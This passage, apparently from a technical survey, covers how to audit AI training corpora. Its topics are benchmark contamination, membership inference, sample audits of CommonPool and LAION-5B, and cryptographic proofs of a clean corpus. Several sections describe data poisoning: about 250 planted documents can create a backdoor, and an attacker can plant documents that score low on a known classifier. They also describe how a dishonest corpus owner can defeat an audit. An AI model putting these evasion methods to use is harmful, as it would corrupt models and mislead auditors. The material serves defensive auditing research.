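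The infini-gram index needs 7 bytes per token, which would be about 42 terabytes for Dolma 3. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this with an FM-index, a structure widely used in bioinformatics that compresses text while keeping it searchable. It takes up 44 percent as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of web text in 99 days on one computer, and estimate that 137 such computers could do it in 19 hours. Storing an index of the whole internet would have cost about $500,000 a month with earlier methods, according to the Allen School (2026), the lead author's computer science school. The new index needs 7 percent of the space of the original infini-gram, so at the same price per gigabyte it would cost about $35,000 a month. But retrieval is slow, and a single document can take several seconds.

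The team cut up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark into overlapping 50-character pieces and searched the corpus for these pieces. They called a question "dirty" if enough of its pieces turned up. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 2.9 billion documents, they found that 28 percent of the questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were dirty, as were 33 percent of those from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. If each of the 277 dirty MMLU questions occurred only once in the corpus, a 1 percent sample would have contained about three of them on average and would have had a 6 percent chance of containing none.

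A match does not always mean that the answer leaked. A language model classified 83 percent of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline as appearing with their answers exactly as in the benchmark, and 11 percent as having no answer beside them. In the January 2025 crawl, those figures were 58 and 30 percent. The 40 percent rate for SQuAD, a reading test, is particularly easy to misread because the test's passages come from Wikipedia and occur in web text whether or not the questions leaked.

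Anyone can query these indexes online. The original infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page also lists an index of the 3.16 billion documents used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an earlier Allen Institute model. An auditor who has the benchmark can therefore check every question against that entire corpus without drawing a sample.

### What exact search misses

*Infini-gram mini* is case-sensitive, so it can miss a copy that differs only in capitalization. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tried the original infini-gram on questions whose presence online was already known. Infini-gram was significantly less accurate than an ordinary web search, which also finds near matches.

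Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters that developers use on the duplicates they had found, to see how many the filters would miss. A search for shared 50-character strings, the method used for GPT-4, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP ones. All the filters combined removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent, respectively.

These figures allow a comparison between a crude string search of the whole corpus and a careful search of a sample. The chance of catching a given duplicate is the search's sensitivity multiplied by the share of the corpus it examines. The careful search covered 1 percent of the pretraining data, so its chance is at most 1 percent. If the filters do equally well on duplicates elsewhere in the corpus, the string search would catch a CodeForces duplicate 6.5 percent of the time, which makes it the better choice even though it misses nearly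 all of them. For MBPP, the careful search of a sample is better.

Newer tools reduce the need to choose between searching a whole corpus and catching reworded questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine for corpora of trillions of tokens that also matches words with similar meanings. It finds reworded questions and those in which only the numbers have changed, such as "Alice has 5 pens" where the original has 8. Developers often still reserve the methods that need more compute for smaller datasets. *IronLLM* (2026) reports checking its pretraining corpus for shared runs of five tokens or words, and using embeddings only on its fine-tuning data.

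### Testing the model when the corpus is closed

Most developers do not let outsiders search their corpus, so auditors have looked for traces of the benchmark in the model. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test based on the order of the questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that memorised the file will assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions. There should be no such systematic difference in a model that never saw the benchmark.

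The auditor computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If j of the random orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is (j + 1)/(m + 1). With 99 random orders and j = 0, the p-value is 0.01, a result that a model not trained on the file would produce at most 1 percent of the time. To reach smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, the researchers cut the file into about 50 pieces, shuffled the questions within each, and used a t-test to check whether the published order was more probable on average.

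The researchers added ten test sets, mostly of 500 to 1,000 questions, to the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The test detected all seven sets that they had added at least ten times and none of the three that they had added once. In further trials, the detection threshold was about four copies. The test found little contamination in the public models of the time. The strongest signal, for Mistral 7B on the easier ARC questions, was borderline given how many combinations of model and test set they had tried.

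Random sampling and the ordering test mostly miss different kinds of leaks. If 1,000 test questions are scattered over separate documents, a 1 percent sample will almost always include at least one, but the ordering test cannot detect them because their published order is lost. If the corpus instead contains ten copies of the complete file, the ordering test would probably detect them, but the sample has only a 9.6 percent chance of including one. Neither method is likely to detect a single copy of the file.

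### Can a model's behaviour prove what it read?

Other methods, known as membership inference, try to tell whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) objects that nobody can say how often such methods raise a false alarm. That would require knowing how well the model would have predicted the text if it had not trained on it, and outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to find out.

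The usual substitute is to test the model on texts written after its training data was collected. But newer texts mention newer events, so the model may do worse on them for that reason alone. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected the source of these texts much earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.

Unpublished drafts do not solve the problem either. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because publishing the books changed what other people wrote. The same could happen with a benchmark question that people discuss online.

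Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long verbatim passages that the model reproduces, statistical watermarks in the text, and random strings called canaries. A benchmark's creators could write 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and publish it with the questions. Because the choice is random, a model that wasn't trained on the published string has at most a 1 percent chance of ranking it among the ten most probable of the 1,000, which bounds the rate of false alarms. The same reasoning bounds false alarms in the ordering test if the creators shuffle the questions before publishing them, as Oren and colleagues recommend. A canary shows only that the model was trained on text containing the string, so it cannot reveal questions that someone copied without it.

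### Testing a whole collection

Evidence about whether a single text was in the training data is often weak, and for ordinary language it can be unclear what counts as having been in the data. Researchers have responded by combining evidence from many related texts, as described in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026).

The most developed version is by Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November. The auditor splits each document into passages and scores how familiar the model seems with each one. A formula then combines the passage scores so that a few very familiar passages can outweigh many unremarkable ones. The auditor scores a set of calibration documents, which are known not to have been in the training data, in the same way. A document's p-value is

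(1 + the number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (1 + the number of calibration documents).

To judge a collection as a whole, the auditor compares its scores with those of the calibration documents, using a measure called energy distance:

2 × E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|.

Here U and U′ are the scores of two random documents from the collection, V and V′ are the scores of two random calibration documents, and E means the average. The distance is zero only if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The auditor then shuffles the documents between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the observed one.

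Finding out which documents were in the training data is harder. The framework uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m. It flags the first r documents, and on average at most a share q of them are false positives. With 100 documents and a q of 10 percent, flagging just one requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 calibration documents.

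Niu and colleagues tried this on scientific papers and Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data is known. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test detected this about 75 percent of the time with 30 papers and always with 100. But it identified fewer than 10 percent of the individual papers that the model had trained on. When they fine-tuned a model on medical questions and answers, the test identified about 75 percent of them. Similarly, a random sample of the corpus can establish that a benchmark leaked without showing which questions did.

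The guarantees hold if the calibration documents are exchangeable with the documents that were not in the training data, meaning that only chance decides which group a document is in. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure from exchangeability raises the error rates by at most the size of that departure, measured in total variation distance. An auditor of a closed model cannot measure this departure directly. In one of Niu and colleagues' tests, using too many long answers for calibration pushed the share of false accusations above the 10 percent limit. They suggest calibrating with texts published after the model's release, but Zhang and colleagues' objection about newer texts applies to this approach.

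Developers of a new benchmark could avoid that problem by withholding a random half of their questions. The two halves would be exchangeable until someone trained on the published questions or wrote about them. A difference in scores between the halves would then be evidence of contamination, though the contamination could come from paraphrases and online discussions as well as the questions themselves.

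## What have sample audits and whole-corpus scans found?

Some auditors of real corpora carefully check a random sample, and others run software over every item. Samples have given useful estimates of how common a kind of content is, while scans have found items that a small sample would nearly always miss. Both methods depend heavily on the detector, and few auditors have measured what their detector misses.

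### A thousandth of CommonPool

CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, which its makers collected from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022. They distribute links, and each user downloads the images separately. They also offer smaller versions. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, states that each is a subset of the larger ones. The smallest has 12.8 million image-caption pairs, a thousandth of the full dataset.

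Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, used this smallest version as a random sample to find out how much personal information the full dataset contains. To look for résumés, they ran software that reads the text in images and searched the results for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". They got 3,770 hits and could download 3,634 of them. They inspected each image and removed those that were illegible, were not résumés or clearly described an invented person, which left 805. They then searched for the people online and confirmed 168 of the résumés, counting one as confirmed only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

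Each image in the full dataset had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, so 168 confirmed résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. For items this rare, the standard deviation of the number found is about the square root of that number, or 13, so an ordinary 95 percent interval would be 143,000 to 193,000. The published interval, 136,000 to 200,000, is wider because the paper estimates three quantities and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent error among them so that the 95 percent confidence applies to all three intervals at once. Each interval therefore extends 2.39 standard deviations either way instead of 1.96, which gives 168 ± 31.03 before scaling up and rounding outward.

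Hong and colleagues call even this a lower bound, because the search could easily miss genuine résumés but was unlikely to add false ones. In a test on 100 random images, their software recognised only 68 percent of the words. Searching the captions produced about 14,000 further hits, more than they could check. The last step excluded people with private profiles. The 805 documents that merely looked genuine would scale up to about 805,000. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for any of these losses.

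They also warn of selection bias. When they downloaded the sample in April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links no longer worked, although all had worked two years earlier. The audit therefore describes what a new user would receive, which is less than early users received. Small samples are also poor at measuring duplicates and "especially the tails", meaning the rarest and most extreme content. A 0.1 percent sample includes both copies from only about one in a million pairs, so it cannot show how many different people the résumés belong to. If CommonPool holds just 250 images of some kind, the sample has a 78 percent chance of containing none of them.

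The auditors did not draw the sample themselves, but that hardly matters for a research dataset whose makers had little to hide.

Unblurred faces are more common than résumés, so a much smaller sample was enough to estimate how many there are. Hong and colleagues used 100,000 random images, which would have contained about one confirmed résumé. CommonPool's download program blurs faces found by a detector called SCRFD. The researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on the sample. It detected faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none, and the researchers confirmed human faces in 854 of them. The rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled to the full dataset, the confirmed cases imply 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. This is again a lower bound, because both detectors can miss the same face.

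Some findings matter without being extrapolated to the whole corpus. The sample contained passports, driver's licences and credit cards with their security codes. The paper argues that any amount of sensitive data can be enough for privacy law to apply.

### Two sample audits from 2021

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 collections of text from five public datasets, each in a particular language or language pair. Their 51 volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each collection, about 21,000 lines out of 18 billion in total. A set of 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, depending on the text and how well the volunteer knew the language.

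The defects were common enough to show up in these tiny samples. In 15 of the 205 collections, the volunteers found no correct lines. In CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, fewer than half the lines were correct in 44 of the 65 languages they checked. The paper's summary describes the 15 worst collections as having no usable text, which is slightly too strong. By the rule of three, up to 3 percent of the lines in such a collection could be correct, unless it was so small that the volunteers read all of it. The difference doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to train on the data.

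The overall figure in the same audit depends heavily on how languages are weighted. In CCAligned, 29 percent of lines were correct if every language counted equally, but 54 percent if each counted in proportion to its size, because the larger languages had cleaner text. The 54 percent figure estimates the chance that a random line from the audited languages is correct, but it depends mainly on a few hundred lines from the largest ones. If a language makes up half of a dataset and 100 of its lines are sampled, judging one line differently changes the weighted average by half a percentage point.

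Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a far larger sample and labelled it with software. They drew 1 percent of the files in a Common Crawl archive from late 2020, which left 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. To measure hate speech, they compared a word list, which flagged 6.4 percent of pages, with two classifiers, which flagged 5.2 and 4.0 percent.

With so many pages, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.02 percentage points. Even if similarities between pages in the same file made it ten times larger, it would be well below the 2.4-point gap between the detectors. The detectors also flagged different pages. The word list picked up racial slurs, one classifier also picked up debates about racial supremacy, and many of the other classifier's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. A sample of 10,000 pages would have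 had a margin of about 0.4 points, so the money spent on the other 5.8 million pages would have been more useful if spent on human labels.

The large sample did allow a test of a common quality filter, which ranks pages by how closely their language resembles Wikipedia's. In the top-ranked third of pages, 0.4 percent contained at least three words from a list of sexual terms, compared with 1.4 percent of all pages. But the hate-speech word list flagged 6.2 percent of the top third, almost as high a share as in the whole sample.

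### The search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the Stanford Internet Observatory's search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Researchers may not legally seek out and view such images, so the team had to identify them without opening them.

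Thiel described the search to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with images that an outside party considered suspicious. It submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material using fingerprints that tolerate small changes, and got no matches. It then tried the images most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and the dataset's explicit-content scores, and PhotoDNA matched some of them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is permitted to view such material, checked the matches.

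PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second, so submitting all 5.8 billion would have taken 37 years. The team next used the confirmed images to find others. LAION-5B comes with an embedding of each image, so the researchers looked up the nearest neighbours of every confirmed image and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. They also used a classifier to search for abuse images not yet in any database, and compared exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from NCMEC.

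The search found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were already dead. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team found, but called this a gut feeling.

A random sample could have revealed the problem. If the dataset contained exactly 3,226 such images, a 0.1 percent sample would have included 3.2 of them on average, and at least one with a probability of

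1 − 0.999^3,226 = 96 percent.

That assumes a perfect detector checking 5.8 million images, which would have taken two weeks at PhotoDNA's speed. A detector that recognised half of the images it was looking for would have lowered the chance to 80 percent. If only the 1,008 confirmed items were real, the chance would have been 64 percent even with a perfect detector.

The sample would have been of almost no use for cleaning the dataset. If it had contained three of the images, the owner could have removed those three, leaving 3,223 in place. The estimate of the total would also have been poor, because three hits are compatible with anything from 600 to 8,800 images. Removing all the images requires checking every item, so the sample's only practical use would have been to show that a full search was necessary.

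### What the clean-up could establish

LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, took it offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. To clean it, LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and more fingerprints from Thiel. It compared these with fingerprints of the dataset's images from early 2023 and removed the 2,236 links that matched.

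LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. It is an upper bound on working links to images on the lists. But LAION also concludes in the announcement that the total number of suspected links is no larger than one or two thousand. This does not follow, because exact fingerprints miss altered images and new images are not on any list.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many links both missed. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links and Thiel's matched 1,714, and the totals imply that between 607 and 625 links were on both. Thiel's list thus contained about 55 percent of the links on the Canadian list. If it contained the same share of all such links, there were about 3,100 to 3,200 in total, some 900 more than LAION removed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting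 how many turn up in a second. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but these lists shared sources, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

### Filtering a whole corpus of text

Text filters have to recognise a subject in any wording, which fingerprints cannot do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove everything related to biological weapons from 550 billion tokens of training text, to see whether models trained on the rest would lack that knowledge.

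The filter has two stages. First, a language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, and simple software searched every document for them. The software passed on documents with at least two of the terms, which were 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of the corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier processed only these documents and selected which to remove. The whole run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours. Filtering, including preparing the classifier, used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

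The researchers measured how much the term list misses. The list caught 98.0 percent of 9,782 test documents about the unwanted subject, which were scientific papers and versions that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. When they added 1,027 relevant web documents, the figure rose to 98.2 percent. That is the increase we would expect if the list caught all 1,027, which it was almost bound to do because the web documents came from those it had already flagged. The test therefore measures the miss rate for text derived from scientific papers, but not for ordinary web pages.

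The researchers could have used a modest sample to estimate the share of relevant documents the list missed. A language model judged about 11 percent of some 75,000 flagged web documents to be relevant, which implies that roughly 1 percent of the corpus was both relevant and flagged. If the researchers had labelled 14,000 random unflagged documents and found none relevant, they could have said with 95 percent confidence that the list missed at most 2 percent of the relevant documents.

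They did have indirect evidence that the filter worked. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing scores 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones between 34 and 37 percent. The models apparently learned little from whatever the filter missed. This kind of test can detect general knowledge but would not expose a backdoor unless the examiner already knew the trigger.

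A stricter filtering threshold misses fewer unwanted documents but discards more good text. *DETER* (2026) describes a filter that removes medical documents. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, it would leave 15 percent of medical documents in the corpus. Removing 99 percent of them required discarding a fifth of all tokens, and on test data fewer than half of the documents removed at that threshold were medical.

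The compute needed for a scan depends mostly on the size of the classifier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that scoring its pool of 1.15 trillion tokens for harmful content took 579 processor-hours. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) calculates that running an 8-billion-parameter classifier on its whole corpus to select factual documents would take more than 200,000 processor-hours. The project instead built a cascade, in which filters that need less compute discard most documents before the large classifier reads the rest. The cascade uses less than a tenth of the compute and keeps about 95 percent of the relevant documents.

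The same developers also tried a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters. Its overall scores were similar to the large classifier's, but it ranked documents quite differently and rejected many of those that improved the model most. An auditor who uses a small classifier to decide what to read should therefore test how it ranks the documents that matter, since it can rank those badly and still have a good average score.

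Developers run quality filters over the whole corpus, but these filters don't reliably catch planted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested several on the output of Iocaine, a tool that feeds nonsense to AI crawlers. In one standard pipeline, a language check removed 94 percent of the output and simple rules removed the rest. The pipeline's trained quality classifier would have kept 90 percent if the text had reached it. Documents from two known poisoning attacks also passed the rules more often than the clean originals, because the attacks had made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers.

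### Scoring everything, then sampling

Careful readers make fewer mistakes than a whole-corpus scan, whose errors go unnoticed, but they cover only a small part of the corpus. An auditor can combine the two methods. A classifier that needs little compute scores every document, and the auditor groups the documents by score. The auditor then draws a random sample from each group, taking a much larger share of the high-scoring documents, and has experts or a strong model examine the samples.

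The results need reweighting, because the sample contains far too many high-scoring documents. If a group has N₁ documents and the auditor reads n₁ of them, each one read stands for N₁/n₁. With two groups, and b₁ and b₂ bad documents found in the samples, the estimated number in the corpus is

N₁ × b₁/n₁ + N₂ × b₂/n₂.

This estimate is correct on average even if the classifier is poor, provided that the careful examination is accurate. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise.

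Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of a billion-document corpus, and the auditor can read 40,000 documents. The table shows a possible result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 10 million | 990 million |
| Documents read | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Bad documents found | 2,000 | 0 |
| Documents that each one read stands for | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Estimated bad documents | 2 million | 0 |
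| 95% range | 1.92 to 2.08 million | 0 to 99,000 |

A uniform sample of 40,000 documents from the same corpus would contain about 80 bad ones, so the estimated number of bad documents in the corpus would have a margin of error of about 440,000. The two-stage design reduces the uncertainty to 80,000 either way among the flagged documents and at most 99,000 among the others.

It also bounds the classifier's sensitivity, which reviewing flags alone, as in Amazon's scan, cannot do. The classifier caught about 2 million bad documents and missed at most 99,000, so its sensitivity is at least 95 percent.

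An auditor gets the most precise estimate by dividing the reading between flagged and unflagged documents in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its documents' labels. Reading more of the flagged documents is therefore not always the best use of the budget. If 1 in 100,000 unflagged documents is bad, 44 percent of the reading should go to unflagged documents, even though the auditor will probably find no bad documents among them.

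LAION-5B shows how much a score can help an audit find rare items. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matching images had explicit-content scores above 0.99. This is partly because the Stanford team started with high-scoring images, but LAION also checked every image against lists that do not depend on the score. LAION later removed 176 million images with scores above 0.45, about 3 percent of the dataset. If nearly all of the 3,226 suspected items were among the removed images, a random sample of 5.8 million of those images would have included about 100 suspected items, compared with three in a uniform sample of the same size from the whole dataset.

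### What remains among the low scores

The design works less well when bad documents are rare. In the example, finding nothing bad in 30,000 unflagged documents still allows for about 100,000 bad ones in the corpus. That many would change an estimate of 2 million only slightly, but it is 400 times the 250 planted documents that can create a simple backdoor.

The bound on sensitivity weakens in the same way. If only 20,000 of the flagged documents were bad, the same clean sample would show only that the classifier catches at least 17 percent of all bad documents. To rule out 250 bad documents among the unflagged ones, the auditor would have to read 11.8 million of them, almost as many as the 11.9 million needed without a classifier. An attacker who can obtain the classifier can test documents on it and plant only those with low scores.

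One bad document in the unflagged sample would change the estimate a great deal, because each sampled document represents 33,000 others. The 95 percent interval for the total number of bad unflagged documents would then run from about 800 to 184,000.

*Beyond the pale* (2026) describes an audit that did not sample the unflagged documents. The researchers used several language models to pick out extremist speech in 200,000 documents drawn at random from the original Dolma corpus. They could not recheck everything the models discarded, and they expected a small random sample of it to contain too few extremist documents for a good estimate. They write, "Therefore we concede defeat here", and treat their result as a lower bound. Even a sample with no extremist documents would have given them an upper bound, though perhaps a loose one.

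The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* confirmed 2.7 percent of the documents in the top score band as severely harmful, but only 3 of 1,000 documents from the two bands below it. At these rates, the two lower bands contain more severely harmful documents in total if together they are more than nine times as large as the top band.

A filter can be a good defence even if it cannot support a certificate. A filter that caught 98 percent of planted documents would miss about five out of 250, and in experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 failed to create a backdoor. But it is difficult to show that a filter performs that well against an attacker whose wording nobody has seen.

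### The audits compared

| Audit | Share examined | Detector | Finding | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 205 text collections | Up to 100 lines each, at most 0.002% of any dataset's sentences | Volunteer readers | No correct line in 15 samples | At most about 3% of lines are correct in each of those 15 |
| Luccioni and Viviano, Common Crawl | 1% of the files in one archive | Word list and two classifiers | 4.0 to 6.4% of pages flagged as hate speech | Precise shares of flagged pages, but only a rough idea of how much hate speech there is |
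| Hong and colleagues, résumés in CommonPool | 0.1% | Keyword search, then manual checks | 168 confirmed | At least 136,000 in the full dataset |
| Hong and colleagues, faces in CommonPool | 0.0008% | Two face detectors, then manual checks | 854 images with unblurred faces | At least 100 million in the full dataset |
| Thiel, LAION-5B | High-scoring images and their neighbours, plus exact matching | Fingerprints and a classifier, with outside checks | 3,226 suspected items, 1,008 confirmed | Abuse material is present, with a minimum number |
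| LAION, LAION-5B | All 5.8 billion links | 16.2 million exact fingerprints, plus Thiel's | 2,236 matches | The matching links are gone; unlisted or altered images may remain |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 550 billion tokens | All documents, with a classifier for those flagged | List of 6,178 terms, then a classifier | 8.4% of documents in the main part flagged | The list catches 98% of relevant text derived from scientific papers; its miss rate on web pages is unknown |

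## Can the owner prove the corpus is clean to an auditor who reads little?

An owner who has scanned every document knows far more about a corpus than an auditor who samples it, but may have reason to lie. Cryptography and complexity theory offer several ways to use the owner's knowledge without trusting the owner. These methods can greatly reduce how much the auditor must read to answer some questions, but not to determine whether a few planted documents are present.

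### Fixing the corpus with a hash tree

The owner can fix the contents of a corpus by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that depends on every document. The usual method is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string, typically 32 bytes long, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. The owner hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing one comma in the corpus changes the root. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training runs, also includes each item's position in its hash, which fixes the order of the items.

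To open a document, the owner gives the auditor the document and the hashes needed to recompute the path up to the root. This takes one hash per level of the tree, or log₂ N for N documents (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026). For Dolma 3, which has 3.87 billion documents, that is 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The auditor needs to store only the root to check that a document belongs to the corpus.

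In an audit, the owner first publishes the root and N. The auditor then chooses which positions to open, or takes them from a public source of random numbers. This order prevents the owner from picking the sample, or from replacing a bad document after learning that it was drawn.

Calculating the positions from the root itself would let the owner cheat, though it would be simpler. After changing a comma in one document, the owner has to recompute only 33 hashes to get a new root and therefore a new sample. If a sample misses the bad documents 5 percent of the time, the owner needs about 20 attempts to find a version of the corpus that passes. To keep the risk of passing a bad corpus at 5 percent even if the owner makes a trillion attempts, an auditor has to read about 31/ε documents instead of 3/ε.

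The auditor must also treat a refusal to open a document as a failure. An owner who is allowed to withhold one document in a thousand, perhaps for privacy reasons, can hide 3.9 million documents in Dolma 3.

A commitment does not stop the owner from padding the corpus. Suppose an auditor reads 11.9 million documents out of a billion, which gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 planted documents. If the owner adds nine billion harmless pages that the model never trains on, the same sample has only a 26 percent chance. The owner can also commit to one corpus and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes that this kind of record shows that nobody has altered the data, but not that the training was done as described.

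Hashes offer an easy way to prove that a corpus contains no exact copies of known documents. If the owner publishes the hash of every document, which takes 124 gigabytes for Dolma 3, anyone can check whether a particular text is in the corpus. The check misses copies that differ by even one character, and it lets competitors find out which public pages the owner used. Adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it keeps the contents private, but then outsiders can no longer search for known texts.

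### An untrusted owner who knows everything

Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, studied how much a prover who knows a whole distribution can help a verifier who can only draw samples from it. Here the prover is the owner and the verifier is the auditor. As in property testing, the auditor must accept a corpus that has the claimed property, provided the owner is honest, and must reject a corpus that is ε-far from the property, whatever the owner does.

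In their simplest protocol, the owner sends one message. Suppose the auditor wants to know how many websites a corpus comes from. The owner sends a list of the websites and the share of the corpus from each. The auditor counts the sites on the list, then checks the list against random documents, as with a declared mixture. With k categories, this takes about √k/ε² documents. For a million websites and an ε of 0.1, the list reduces the number of documents from 7.2 million to 100,000. The owner can lie only by sending a false list, and a list that is far from the truth will probably fail the check. The same protocol works for any property that the auditor can calculate from the list.

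A list of a million shares takes up only a few megabytes, but if each distinct text is a category, the list may have billions of entries. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) gives a protocol that avoids sending the list. It works for properties that do not depend on what the categories are called, such as their number or the entropy. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026), the protocol needs two messages and about √k samples for k categories, instead of nearly k samples. For the distinct texts in Dolma 3, that is roughly 62,000 documents instead of 175 million, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε. A follow-up, *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, addresses how much computing the owner must do.

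The two-message protocol relies on the auditor keeping some random choices secret. This is a problem with a hash tree, because an owner who opens documents on request knows which ones the auditor has drawn. The auditor could instead sample from a copy held by a third party. Another solution is a public-coin protocol, in which the auditor sends the owner only random bits that are independent of the sample. The two can then finish their exchange before the auditor draws any documents, so the owner can safely see the sample later. The best public-coin protocol that Du and colleagues cite needs about k^(2/3) samples, or 2.5 million for the distinct texts in Dolma 3.

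*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extended the approach to almost any property that a computer can decide in reasonable time from the full list of shares. The protocol has four messages and needs about √k/ε² samples. It relies on hash functions, so an owner with unlimited computing power could cheat. The protocol also handles claims that are only roughly true, which take many samples to test without the owner's help.

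An auditor with stronger access to the corpus needs even fewer samples. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) lets the verifier do more than draw plain samples, such as request a random item from a chosen set of categories. According to Du and colleagues, the number of samples then grows only as a power of log k. An auditor with a search index could make such requests, but would have to trust whoever runs the index.

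### Proving a difference is easier than proving a match

For some claims, the owner cannot reduce the number of documents the auditor must read. Suppose the owner claims that all k categories are equally large. This claim specifies the whole mixture, so the auditor can work out an honest owner's answers without asking. Those answers lead the auditor to accept the claim if it is true, and no answers do if it is far from true. The auditor therefore has a test that works without an owner, and every such test needs about √k documents.

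Chiesa and Gur used this argument for equal categories, but it applies equally to any mixture that the owner declares in full.

The opposite claim turns out to be easy to verify. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, published in November, describe a protocol with which an owner can prove that a mixture is far from even. For a corpus drawn from a list of a million websites, each round goes as follows:

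1. The auditor secretly flips a coin. On heads, the auditor draws a random document from the corpus and notes which website it comes from. On tails, the auditor picks a website at random from the list.
2. The auditor sends the name of the website to the owner.
3. The owner guesses how the coin fell.

The owner's best strategy is to guess heads whenever the website has at least an average share of the corpus. Suppose the corpus comes in equal amounts from half of the websites. On heads, the website is always in that half, so the owner guesses right. On tails, the website is in that half 50 percent of the time, and the owner guesses wrong in those cases, so the owner is right in 75 percent of rounds overall. If the corpus is spread evenly over all the sites, heads and tails produce the same distribution of names, and no strategy is right more than 50 percent of the time. In general, the best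 possible success rate is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the corpus and an even mixture.

After 50 rounds, the auditor accepts if the owner has guessed right at least 32 times. In this example, the auditor errs less than 4 percent of the time in either case and draws 25 documents on average. An auditor working alone would need a few thousand documents. When d is only 0.1, the protocol takes about 1,100 rounds and 550 documents. Neither number depends on how many websites there are.

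The owner has to reveal very little. In a refined version, the owner of an uneven corpus guesses right almost every time, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the answers except how its own coin fell. Canonne and colleagues also adapted the protocol for two owners who each know only their own dataset and want to show that the datasets differ.

An owner could easily prove that a corpus is very different from a known bad dataset, but this proof would rarely help an auditor looking for harmful data, because the corpus could still contain part of that dataset.

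The table compares the number of documents the auditor needs with and without the owner's help, for a million categories and an ε of 0.1. The first row and the 550 in the last row include the constants for roughly 95 percent confidence. The other figures leave out constants, and those for interactive proofs also leave out logarithmic factors and a factor for cryptographic security.

| Question | Without help | With the owner's help |
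|---|---|---|
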